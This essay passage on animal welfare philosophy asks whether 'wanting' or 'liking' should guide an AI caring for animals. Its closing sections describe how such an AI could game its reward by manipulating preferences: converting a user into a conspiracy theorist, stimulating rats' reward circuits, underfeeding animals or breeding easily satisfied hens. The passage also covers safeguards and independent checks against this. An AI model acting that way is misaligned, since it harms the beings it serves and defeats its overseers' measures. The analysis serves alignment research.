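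Pallies also discusses Berridge's work, and doubts both that "wanting" makes a thing good for an animal and that "liking" is pleasure. Some readers might use these two claims to argue that the split between "wanting" and "liking" shows that some things are good for us even though we take no pleasure in them. Pallies suspects that "wanting" and "liking" are modules in the brain, and that it is uncertain how they relate to the desires and pleasures of a whole person.

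His main argument varies Parfit's example of the addict. This addict wears a device on the wrist that releases the drug when a button is pressed. Every so often the addict feels an urge, presses the button, and the urge disappears. The addict never suffers from going without the drug, and takes no pleasure in having it or thinking about it. Pallies finds it implausible that this person is better off than someone with no drug and no urges, and concludes that pure "wanting" of something does not make it good for anyone.

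The example is convincing, but it describes a very simple urge. The addict presses the button and forgets about it, whereas the rats kept sniffing and chewing the rod that attracted them. Someone who thinks fascination matters could accept Pallies's verdict on the addict and still say that the rats gained something. Pallies answers that his theory already counts gusto of that kind if it is pleasant, and he sees no reason to count it if it is only an urge. On his view, the rats' fascination with the rod was good for them only if they enjoyed the fascination itself, which none of the shock-rod experiments measured.

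David Chalmers's philosophical Vulcans, which are conscious but feel neither pleasure nor displeasure, are a harder case for this view. They might still want to advance science, help others or raise a family, and Chalmers thinks they value these goals. Pallies denies that a Vulcan's attitude to such goals makes achieving them good for it. He asks what in a Vulcan's experience could make a goal matter to it if it feels no excitement, worry or satisfaction about that goal. His denial seems harsh when applied to a creature that has thought about its life and decided what is worth doing. But neither rat is likely to have done that, so even a reader who disagrees with Pallies about Vulcans need not think the rat's pursuit of the rod is good for it.

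### Can "wanting" be bad in itself?

"Wanting" the rod may have made the rat's life worse. Tomasik mentions drug addicts and people who keep stimulating their own brains because of intense cravings, even when they don't enjoy it, and quotes the economist Robin Hanson's remark that "wanting without liking is hell". Tomasik agrees that satisfying such cravings seems the wrong thing to aim for, though he notes that libertarians, economists and some utilitarians may care more about what an agent wants than about what it enjoys.

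Hanson's remark could mean that wanting something you can't get is miserable. Fanciullo's account covers this, because disappointment feels bad. Pallies's account covers it too. He describes a hungry diner who sees someone else's meal arrive and swings between the unpleasant thought of being hungry and the pleasant thought of eating soon. Being without the meal is bad for the diner, getting it is good, and the craving itself feels both good and bad. If this is right, a craving becomes mostly unpleasant only when the individual has little hope of satisfying it or, like some addicts, no longer looks forward to the reward.

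It could also mean that it is bad to keep getting what you want and never enjoy it. Pallies's addict with the wrist device does this and doesn't seem to be in hell, since the activity is pointless but not unpleasant. So if joyless "wanting" is bad, it is probably because of how the craving feels or because it keeps the individual from better things. For example, a rat that spends a third of a session beside an electrified rod has less time for anything else.

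Lukas Gloor goes further than either reading. In his view, which he calls tranquilism, a moment of experience is bad for someone if it contains a craving for things to be different. On this view, a moment with no such craving can't be improved, even if it contains no pleasure, and pleasure is worth having mainly because it replaces or prevents cravings.

If the rat at the rod craved the rod in this sense, then under tranquilism its "wanting" was a harm, on top of the pain of the shocks. A control rat resting in the far corner would be fine as it was. More strangely, if the rat without dopamine is fed and comfortable and craves nothing, sugar can't make its life any better, however much it enjoys the taste. Many people will take that as a reason to reject the theory, since the enjoyment seems worth having even for an animal that wouldn't have missed it.

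It is also uncertain whether incentive salience is a craving in Gloor's sense. A craving for change involves dissatisfaction with how things are. Incentive salience pulls an animal towards something, which might feel more like excitement. On Berridge's account, hunger works mostly in this way. Some of the rats worked to turn on the laser for themselves, which would be surprising if it made them miserable. But this isn't decisive, because an animal in a state of "wanting" might work for more of it without enjoying it.

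Researchers could look for signs of distress that don't involve pursuit. They could show a rat a cue for food that it can see but can't reach, and record whether it makes the 22-kilohertz calls that rats make after a shock. If rats with raised dopamine called more than other rats when the cue was present, but behaved like them when it was absent, that would suggest that unsatisfied "wanting" feels bad to them. Repeating the test with food within reach would show whether "wanting" is also unpleasant when rats can get the food but don't "like" it any more than usual.

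### Could several things count?

We don't have to choose a single ingredient of welfare. A mixed theory can count felt pleasure and pain, felt desires, beliefs about what is good or bad, and perhaps even choices. These can come apart, so each could favour a different outcome for the same animal:

| What counts | Rat that returns to the rod | Rat without dopamine that tastes sugar |
|---|---|---|
| Felt pleasure and pain | Bad, if the shocks still hurt | Good, if the rat feels its "liking" |
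| Felt desire | Good if the rod's pull is felt, bad if the aversion to the shock is felt | No benefit, unless the taste attracts the rat once it arrives |
| Beliefs about good and bad | Unclear | Unclear |
| Choice | Good, if the rat is choosing | No benefit |

Choice has the weakest claim to matter in itself. A person with locked-in syndrome can hardly move, and so can make very few choices that others could observe, but things can matter to that person as much as to anyone. If a creature carried out a plan with no feeling, desire or belief about value behind it, it is hard to see what the creature could care about. Choices may matter only as evidence of the feelings, desires and beliefs behind them.

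Beliefs about value matter more in people. An addict can sincerely believe that it would be better to stop, and many would give that belief more weight than the craving. But *Desire theories of welfare and nonhuman animals* points out that if only considered preferences counted, many animals would not count at all, even though they can suffer. The same essay suggests that suffering already involves a judgement, which the animal feels without reasoning. If so, a rat hurt by the rod has in a sense judged it bad. But the rat's attraction to the rod might then be a felt judgement that it is good, and we would still have to compare the two.

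That leaves feelings and felt desires, and a mixed theory needs a way to weigh them against each other. There is no generally accepted way to do this. We can't measure one by the other, because the strength of a desire may be a poor guide to how much pleasure its satisfaction brings. If we measured pleasure by pursuit, we would miss the enjoyment of the rat without dopamine.

One proposal is to measure a felt desire by how firmly it holds an animal's attention. This measure fits incentive salience well, but may give it too much weight. The attracted rats spent much of each session close to the rod, while each shock lasted only a moment. If time spent near the rod is a rough guide to attention, the desire for the rod could outweigh the pain, and the theory would imply that the laser had improved these rats' lives.

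A defender could give brief, intense pain far more weight than its duration suggests, but the rat's attraction to the rod would still count in the rod's favour. The other option is to count attention only when the animal enjoys, or would enjoy, what it is attending to. That would exclude the rod if the rat gets no pleasure from it, but it would make the value of a felt desire depend on pleasure, as Pallies does.

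## Which signal should an AI take as the animal's preference?

Designers will probably have to choose a signal before philosophers agree about welfare. An AI that runs a barn or a laboratory will act on some evidence of what its animals prefer, even if nobody chose it.

### What have people proposed?

Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition starts from living humans. Moret (2023), in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, would extend it to every being with a non-negligible chance of being sentient. Under this Sentientist Coherent Extrapolated Volition, the AI would aim at what all these beings would agree they wanted if they had much longer to think, in better circumstances. It would build a detailed model of each animal's mind and improve the model's knowledge and reasoning, without changing the animal's own brain. The AI would then be guided by what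 the improved models wanted.

Following the researcher Seth Baum, Moret lists three matters that designers can't leave to the AI: whose interests count, how to identify those interests, and how to combine them. Moret answers the first but gives no method for identifying an animal's interests. The closest thing to one is the claim that all sentient beings at least want to have positive experiences and be free from negative ones. Moret describes these as desires, so the claim doesn't clearly favor "liking", which can occur without desire. The rat without dopamine, for example, licks at sugar but shows no desire for it.

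Designers who extrapolate an animal's preferences still choose a signal when they decide how to improve their model of the animal. Knowing more would not obviously help the rat at the electrified rod, which has already had plenty of shocks to learn from. It would have to judge its own attraction to the rod, and rats presumably don't judge their own desires. Moret replies that people can't work out their extrapolated volitions either, and that the improvements would supply the missing abilities in both cases. But the designers would still have to decide whether the improved rat judges its desires by how strongly things attract it, in which case it would endorse the rod, or by how things feel, in which case it would probably reject it.

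In *AI Ethics and Value Alignment for Nonhuman Animals*, Ziesche (2021) links behavioural measures to revealed preferences and physiological measures to wellbeing, with brain recordings as the ideal. This resembles the split between "wanting" and "liking", but it groups the evidence differently. Ziesche counts facial expressions as behaviour, which puts a rat's licking at sugar in the same group as its pressing a lever for sugar. Ziesche also treats brain activity as a measure of wellbeing, although a burst of dopamine may show only that the rat "wants" something.

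Ziesche mainly proposes giving AI systems the raw data, because people who want meat, milk or land may draw self-serving conclusions about what animals need. That worry is reasonable, but Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to raw behaviour as well as to summaries of it, so the AI would still need an assumption about which behaviour reveals what an animal values.

Newer work is mostly about getting AI to care about animals at all. Tse, Moret and colleagues argue in *AI Alignment: The Case for Including Animals* (2025) that AI should have at least a basic concern for animal welfare and prevent harm to animals when this requires little sacrifice. In a reply to critics, *Navigating AI-Animal Alignment* (2026), they explain that they had practical reasons for asking only for basic concern, and that some applications should aim higher.

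*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes how training a language model on a small number of synthetic documents made it more compassionate towards animals without harming its abilities. It also introduces ANIMA, a test of compassionate reasoning about animal welfare. *Which types of AI alignment research are most likely to be…*, an essay that reviews 12 categories of AI safety research, favours giving AI a general notion of respecting beings' preferences over making it do what its users want at the moment.

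An AI could have all these qualities and still not know whether to take the rod out of the cage. Designers who instil only compassion could reasonably leave factual questions, such as whether hens have hedonic hotspots, to a more capable system. It makes less sense to leave this question to that system, because more facts about the rat would not show whether its preference is what it pursues or what it enjoys.

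### Six rules

These are the main rules that designers could adopt:

- Pursuit: count whatever the animal chooses or works for.
- Reaction: count whatever the animal "likes" when it gets it.
- Agreement: count a want only if the animal also "likes" having it fulfilled.
- Override: count pursuit by default, but let evidence of "liking" or distress correct it.
- Removal: count what the animal would pursue without the drug or other manipulation.
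- Weighing: keep both signals and give each a weight.

The reasons for using pursuit are largely practical. Researchers can observe it in almost any species, including insects, even when the thing pursued produces no reaction anyone knows how to score. It also leaves the decision to the animal. Developers already treat people this way. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that many recommender systems show users what they are most likely to engage with, assuming that they find it most rewarding. However, *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough even for people, who may click on a link without benefiting from it.

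An AI that goes by an animal's reactions uses the most direct evidence of pleasure available, and nearly every theory of welfare gives pleasure some importance. It doesn't count the animal's attraction to a cue that leads to nothing good. It can also help an animal that is too ill or damaged to seek anything for itself.

Requiring wanting and liking to agree suits designers who mainly worry about acting on a false preference. The AI would not count an attraction without enjoyment, or a reflexive lick at something the animal never seeks. This requirement also fits Heathwood's suggestion that anyone genuinely attracted to a thing takes pleasure in having it.

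Override uses the plentiful data on what animals pursue, and needs the scarcer evidence about "liking" only when something seems wrong. Ziesche similarly suggests that an AI that had worked out an animal's long-term values could override its "less smart preferences". But Ziesche's reason for overriding them is health. The examples are animals that eat unhealthy food or lick their wounds, which Ziesche says may be pleasant in the short run. An AI that followed this suggestion could stop a dog from doing something it both "wanted" and "liked".

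The removal rule matches most people's first reaction to the shock-rod experiment, which is to switch off the laser and see what the rat does. With the laser off, the rat avoided the rod. The rule doesn't require measuring pleasure, so it might work for species whose facial expressions we can't read.

Weighing the signals keeps all the evidence, so it is the natural choice for someone who thinks pleasure and felt desire both matter. The AI doesn't always have to combine the signals into one number. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe ways to represent preferences with several scores, or with ranges, that leave some options unranked. An AI built this way could report that it has no ranking for those options and ask a person to decide.

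### Testing the rules on five cases

Suppose an AI looks after five of the animals described earlier, and has one decision to make about each:

- A rat keeps returning to the electrified rod while the laser is working. The AI can remove the rod.
- A rat has lost most of its dopamine. The AI can put sugar water in its mouth.
- A rat that has always hated a strong salt solution is short of sodium for the first time and has just rushed to the salt lever. The AI can offer it the solution.
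- A rat sensitized by cocaine is working hard for more. The AI can supply it.
- A healthy rat is drinking sugar water. The AI can inject an opioid droplet into a hedonic hotspot to increase the rat's "liking" for it.

| Rule | Shock rod | No dopamine | Salt lever | Cocaine | Opioid droplet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuit | Leave the rod | No sugar | Offer salt | Supply it | Inject if the rat seeks it |
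| Reaction | Remove the rod if shocks hurt | Give sugar | Withhold on past record; offer after a fresh taste | No taste reaction to score | Inject |
| Agreement | Remove the rod if shocks hurt | No sugar | Withhold on past record; offer after a fresh taste | Supply it if "liked" | Inject if the rat seeks it |
| Override | Remove the rod if shocks hurt | Give sugar | Offer salt, unless the past record overrides | Supply it, unless disliked | Inject |
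| Removal | Remove the rod | Give sugar if the damage counts as a manipulation | Withhold if the shortage counts as a manipulation | Withhold | Don't inject |
| Weighing | Depends on the weights | Give sugar | Offer after a fresh taste; otherwise depends on the weights | Depends on the weights | Inject |

Pursuit fails badly as a signal of preference for the rat without dopamine. The rat works for neither sugar nor quinine, so a program that infers values from the ratio of choices would have to divide zero by zero. If the program treated the two as equally good, it would be wrong, because the rat licks in response to sugar and gapes in response to quinine. More seriously, the rat would starve with food within reach, and an AI that equated preference with pursuit would have to conclude that the rat preferred not to eat. Requiring wanting and "liking" to agree also fails, because the rat has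 no want for its "liking" to confirm.

An AI that relied on a record of past "liking" would misjudge the rat's preference in the salt lever case. The rat's reactions before the salt shortage would make salt look like about the worst thing to offer, so the AI would withhold what the rat's body needed. The rat's rush to the lever shows immediately that something has changed.

An AI could avoid this mistake by checking how the rat reacts to the solution now. It could put a drop in the rat's mouth and see whether the rat licks or gapes.

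Current reactions matter just as much if the AI weighs the two signals. Suppose it scores pursuit and reaction from −1 to 1 and combines them like this:

score = w × pursuit + (1 − w) × reaction

Here w is the weight on pursuit, between 0 and 1. The AI provides the thing if the score is positive and withholds it if the score is negative. With these invented numbers, it should end up removing the rod and offering the salt:

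| Case | Pursuit | Reaction | Weights that give the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shock rod | 0.8 | −0.6 | Below 0.43 |
| Salt, using past reactions | 0.9 | −0.9 | Above 0.5 |
| Salt, after a fresh taste | 0.9 | 0.9 | Any |

If the AI relies on past reactions, no single weight gives the right answer for both the rod and the salt. A single weight might work with other numbers, but the two cases would still look alike in the AI's records, because in both a rat eagerly approaches something that has always turned out badly. The rats react differently only when they reach it. The rat that is short of sodium licks at the salt, while the other flinches from the rod, though a flinch alone is weak evidence of pain.

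The sensitized rat is a harder case because it may still "like" the drug that it "wants" too much. Agreement and override would then count the craving as a preference, since they test only whether the rat "likes" what it gets. Comparing the rat's choices with its taste reactions could reveal excess "wanting" for sugar, but not for intravenous cocaine, which the rat doesn't taste.

Removal does better in this case, at least in theory. But stopping the drug does not remove the sensitization, so the AI would have to estimate what the rat would have wanted if it had never had cocaine, perhaps by observing rats that have never had it.

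The right answer is less obvious for the opioid droplet. The droplet acts on circuits that probably help to produce pleasure, so the extra licking may well reflect extra enjoyment. If it does, a hedonist should count that in the droplet's favour. But an AI scored on licking would have no reason to prefer the droplet to a method that moves the rat's tongue without giving it any pleasure, and little reason to improve anything else in the cage.

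Override handles the first three cases best, provided the AI uses the animal's current reactions to correct too little pursuit as well as too much. The AI would then take away the rod if the shocks hurt, give sugar to the rat without dopamine, and offer the salt. Override provides no good answer in the cocaine case, and it gives the AI a reason to inject the droplet.

### Is it paternalistic to override an animal's choice?

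Someone might object that the AI has no right to decide that an animal doesn't really want what it is trying to get. People resent it when others decide this about them, and an animal can't even complain.

One reply is that overriding a craving isn't always disrespectful, even to a person. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, note that public health services consider it legitimate to intervene when addiction has shaped a person's preferences. Bioethicists likewise distinguish autonomous preferences from those formed under coercion or illness. When paternalism towards adults is wrong, it is largely because it sets aside their considered judgement about their own lives. A rat probably has no such judgement, although some control over its surroundings may still matter to it.

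The AI's reason for the override also matters. If it removes the rod because the shocks hurt the rat, it is acting on the rat's own response. If it stops a dog from licking a wound when the dog enjoys it, it is acting on a human idea of what is good for the dog. Vets do this with good reason, but designers should describe it as protecting the dog's health, not as following the dog's preference.

More worryingly, people might use the rule as an excuse. A farmer who didn't want to pay for the brushes that cows work to reach could say there was no evidence of "liking" and have the AI ignore the cows' efforts. To prevent this, designers could require evidence that an animal finds something unpleasant before the AI overrides the animal's efforts to get it. If nobody had measured "liking", the AI would then still go by the cows' choice.

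The AI should also prefer the least intrusive remedy. Switching off the laser would leave the rat free to go anywhere in the chamber, and it would then avoid the rod on its own. Confining the rat to one corner would also prevent the shocks, but take away much more of its control.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest aligning an AI with standards suited to its role instead of with anyone's preferences. They want everyone with a stake in these standards to negotiate and agree on them. A system that managed a kennel, for example, could follow the standards of a good keeper, who doesn't let a dog eat itself sick. But dogs can't take part in the negotiation, so someone would have to represent them, and that person would need evidence of what dogs prefer.

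### What about companions, offspring and freedom?

The mouth movements used to measure "liking" are reactions to taste and last only seconds. Carrying a stray pup back to the nest may matter far more to a mother rat than drinking sugar water, but these movements would not show that. An AI that relied on them alone might give her plenty of sugar but take away her pups.

A defender of the reaction rule could answer that companionship consists of many moments, and that the AI should add them up. The AI could count the calls rats make during play and the calls they make after a shock, and compare rats kept together with rats kept alone. This would detect some of the benefits of company. But it would miss any value companions have apart from how the animal feels, and it would not work for species that make no informative calls.

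The objection also applies to many measures of "wanting". Kanwal and Tran describe four layers of human preference: immediate wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values. A rat's burst of interest in a lever and its licking both belong to the first layer. Animals may have few preferences in the last two layers, but some of their goals, such as raising a litter, plausibly last for days or weeks.

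An AI could miss such a goal even if it measured each moment perfectly. If it scores a cow's social life by whether another cow is beside her, ten hours with one familiar companion will earn the same score as an hour with each of ten strangers. To tell these apart, the AI has to track who the companions were. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue more generally that a reward depending only on the present state can't express preferences about how things unfold over time, and they recommend richer representations that can.

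An animal also can't pursue or enjoy something it has never come across. A cow that has spent her life indoors may show no interest in a closed door that leads to a pasture. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* includes "adaptive" among the faults of revealed preferences, and hers may have adapted to the barn. The AI could open the door and give her several days to explore before recording her choices.

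For long-lasting goods like these, what an animal keeps returning to over several weeks is probably better evidence of its preference than any reaction an observer can score. That favours using pursuit as the default signal. But if the AI lets the animal try something first, the experience may change what the animal wants. With pasture this is harmless or even the aim, but a few trial doses of cocaine might begin to sensitize a rat.

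### What is an animal's normal state?

To remove a manipulation, the AI has to decide what counts as one. The laser seems an easy case, but the experimenters also used drugs to make the rats short of sodium. An AI that ignored the effects of drugs would conclude that these rats hate salt, and would withhold it from animals that needed it and had just rushed to get it.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar difficulty with people. In his "natural" state, a man called Bob never wants an AI to show him conspiracy theories. In his "influenced" state, after the AI has turned him into a conspiracy theorist, he always wants to see them. Most readers will side with the natural Bob, but Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same mathematical structure can make the influence seem desirable.

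The two rat experiments are a real example of two such stories. In both, a rat avoids something in its ordinary state, then approaches it after experimenters change its brain or body. That description doesn't show that the change created a need for salt in one case and a pointless attraction to the rod in the other.

Farm animals may have no normal state to return to. If we ask what a meat chicken would want if people had not bred it to grow so fast, we are asking about a different bird. A patient with Parkinson's disease is hardly more themselves without medicine either, even if one of the drugs has caused an urge to gamble.

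A defender of the removal rule could avoid the word "normal" and ask whether getting the thing is good for the animal in its present state. The rat that is short of sodium licks at the salt and its body needs it, so its want counts. That seems right, but it depends on evidence about "liking" or health, which the removal rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

If a want disappears when someone switches off a laser or stops a drug, the AI should still treat that as a reason to look more closely at how the animal reacts to getting what it wants. Some of those wants will turn out to be needs, as the want for salt did.

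### Could the AI change the signal?

An AI could change an animal's preferences as well as read them. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) describes it as a widely recognised problem that current methods for fine-tuning language models treat human preferences as static. An AI that controlled an animal's food, housing and medicine would have far more influence over it than a chatbot has over its user.

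Carroll and colleagues show how the incentive arises. Suppose the AI's score at each step is Bob's evaluation at that moment, and leaving him alone scores zero. The first time the AI shows him conspiracy theories, it loses 100 points because he hates them. He then becomes a conspiracy theorist, and each later showing adds 100 points. The total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and 100 after three, so an AI that plans more than two steps ahead gets a higher total by converting him than by leaving him alone.

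An AI scored on what a rat pursues could make the rat favour the cheaper of two rewards by pairing that reward with laser stimulation of the brain. If it were scored on "liking", it could inject opioid droplets into the brain instead. Scoring it on both signals would not prevent this, because an opioid droplet in the accumbens hotspot increases both eating and "liking".

If the AI were scored only at mealtimes, it could improve both signals without touching the brain, by underfeeding the animal. It could also make food cues more attractive by delivering food unpredictably. Designers could reduce the incentive to underfeed by scoring the whole day, because a hungry hen that spends hours pecking at an empty feeder would then lower the score.

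If an AI judges everything by the preferences an animal had when the AI first met it, the AI gains nothing by changing them, but Carroll and colleagues show that this safeguard can lock in a bad starting point. In their example, if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist at the start, the AI will keep showing him conspiracy theories forever. Similarly, an AI that first met a rat after sensitization would keep supplying cocaine, even if the craving later faded.

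Planning only a short way ahead can help. An AI that looked one step ahead would leave the natural Bob alone, because it would lose 100 points on the first step. But Carroll and colleagues warn that a shorter horizon can create other incentives to influence people. A short horizon can also miss the many benefits that take time to appear. For example, a sick animal may hate its treatment for a week before it recovers.

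Moret considers a related form of tampering, in which the AI creates huge numbers of new minds that are very easy to satisfy. On a farm, this could mean breeding hens that are content in bare cages. Moret proposes that at every moment, the AI should serve the extrapolated volitions of the beings that exist then, so new beings would gain influence only once they existed. The hens alive today would in effect decide what kind of hens came next. This removes the AI's incentive to fill the barn with contented hens just to raise its score, but it is hard to say what a hen's extrapolated volition about breeding would be.

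The same principle could apply to changes in a living animal. The AI would have to judge any change to what a rat "wants" or "likes" by the rat's signals before the change. That would rule out some sudden manipulations, such as pairing the laser with a rod that the rat avoids. It could still allow gradual manipulations, if each small step were acceptable to the rat as altered by the previous step.

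A stricter test would allow a change only if the animal's signals both before and after favoured it. But a nervous puppy avoids strangers, and an AI following this test could never help it get used to them, even if the grown dog would enjoy their company. Carroll and colleagues found the same trade-off when they compared eight ways of defining alignment for people whose preferences change. Each definition either allowed undesirable influence or was so cautious that the AI should do nothing in many situations. The researchers remain cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without having solved this problem.

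Designers could do something similar for animals by banning particular methods regardless of how those methods affect the scores. They could forbid an AI to stimulate an animal's reward circuits, give the animal sensitizing drugs without a medical reason, or keep it hungry to make its meals more rewarding, but still let the AI introduce a puppy to visitors. People who don't control the AI's score could check some of the animals using measures the AI was never trained to improve. If rats licked more at their sugar but also made more distress calls between meals, the checkers would have reason to examine how the AI had been feeding the rats.
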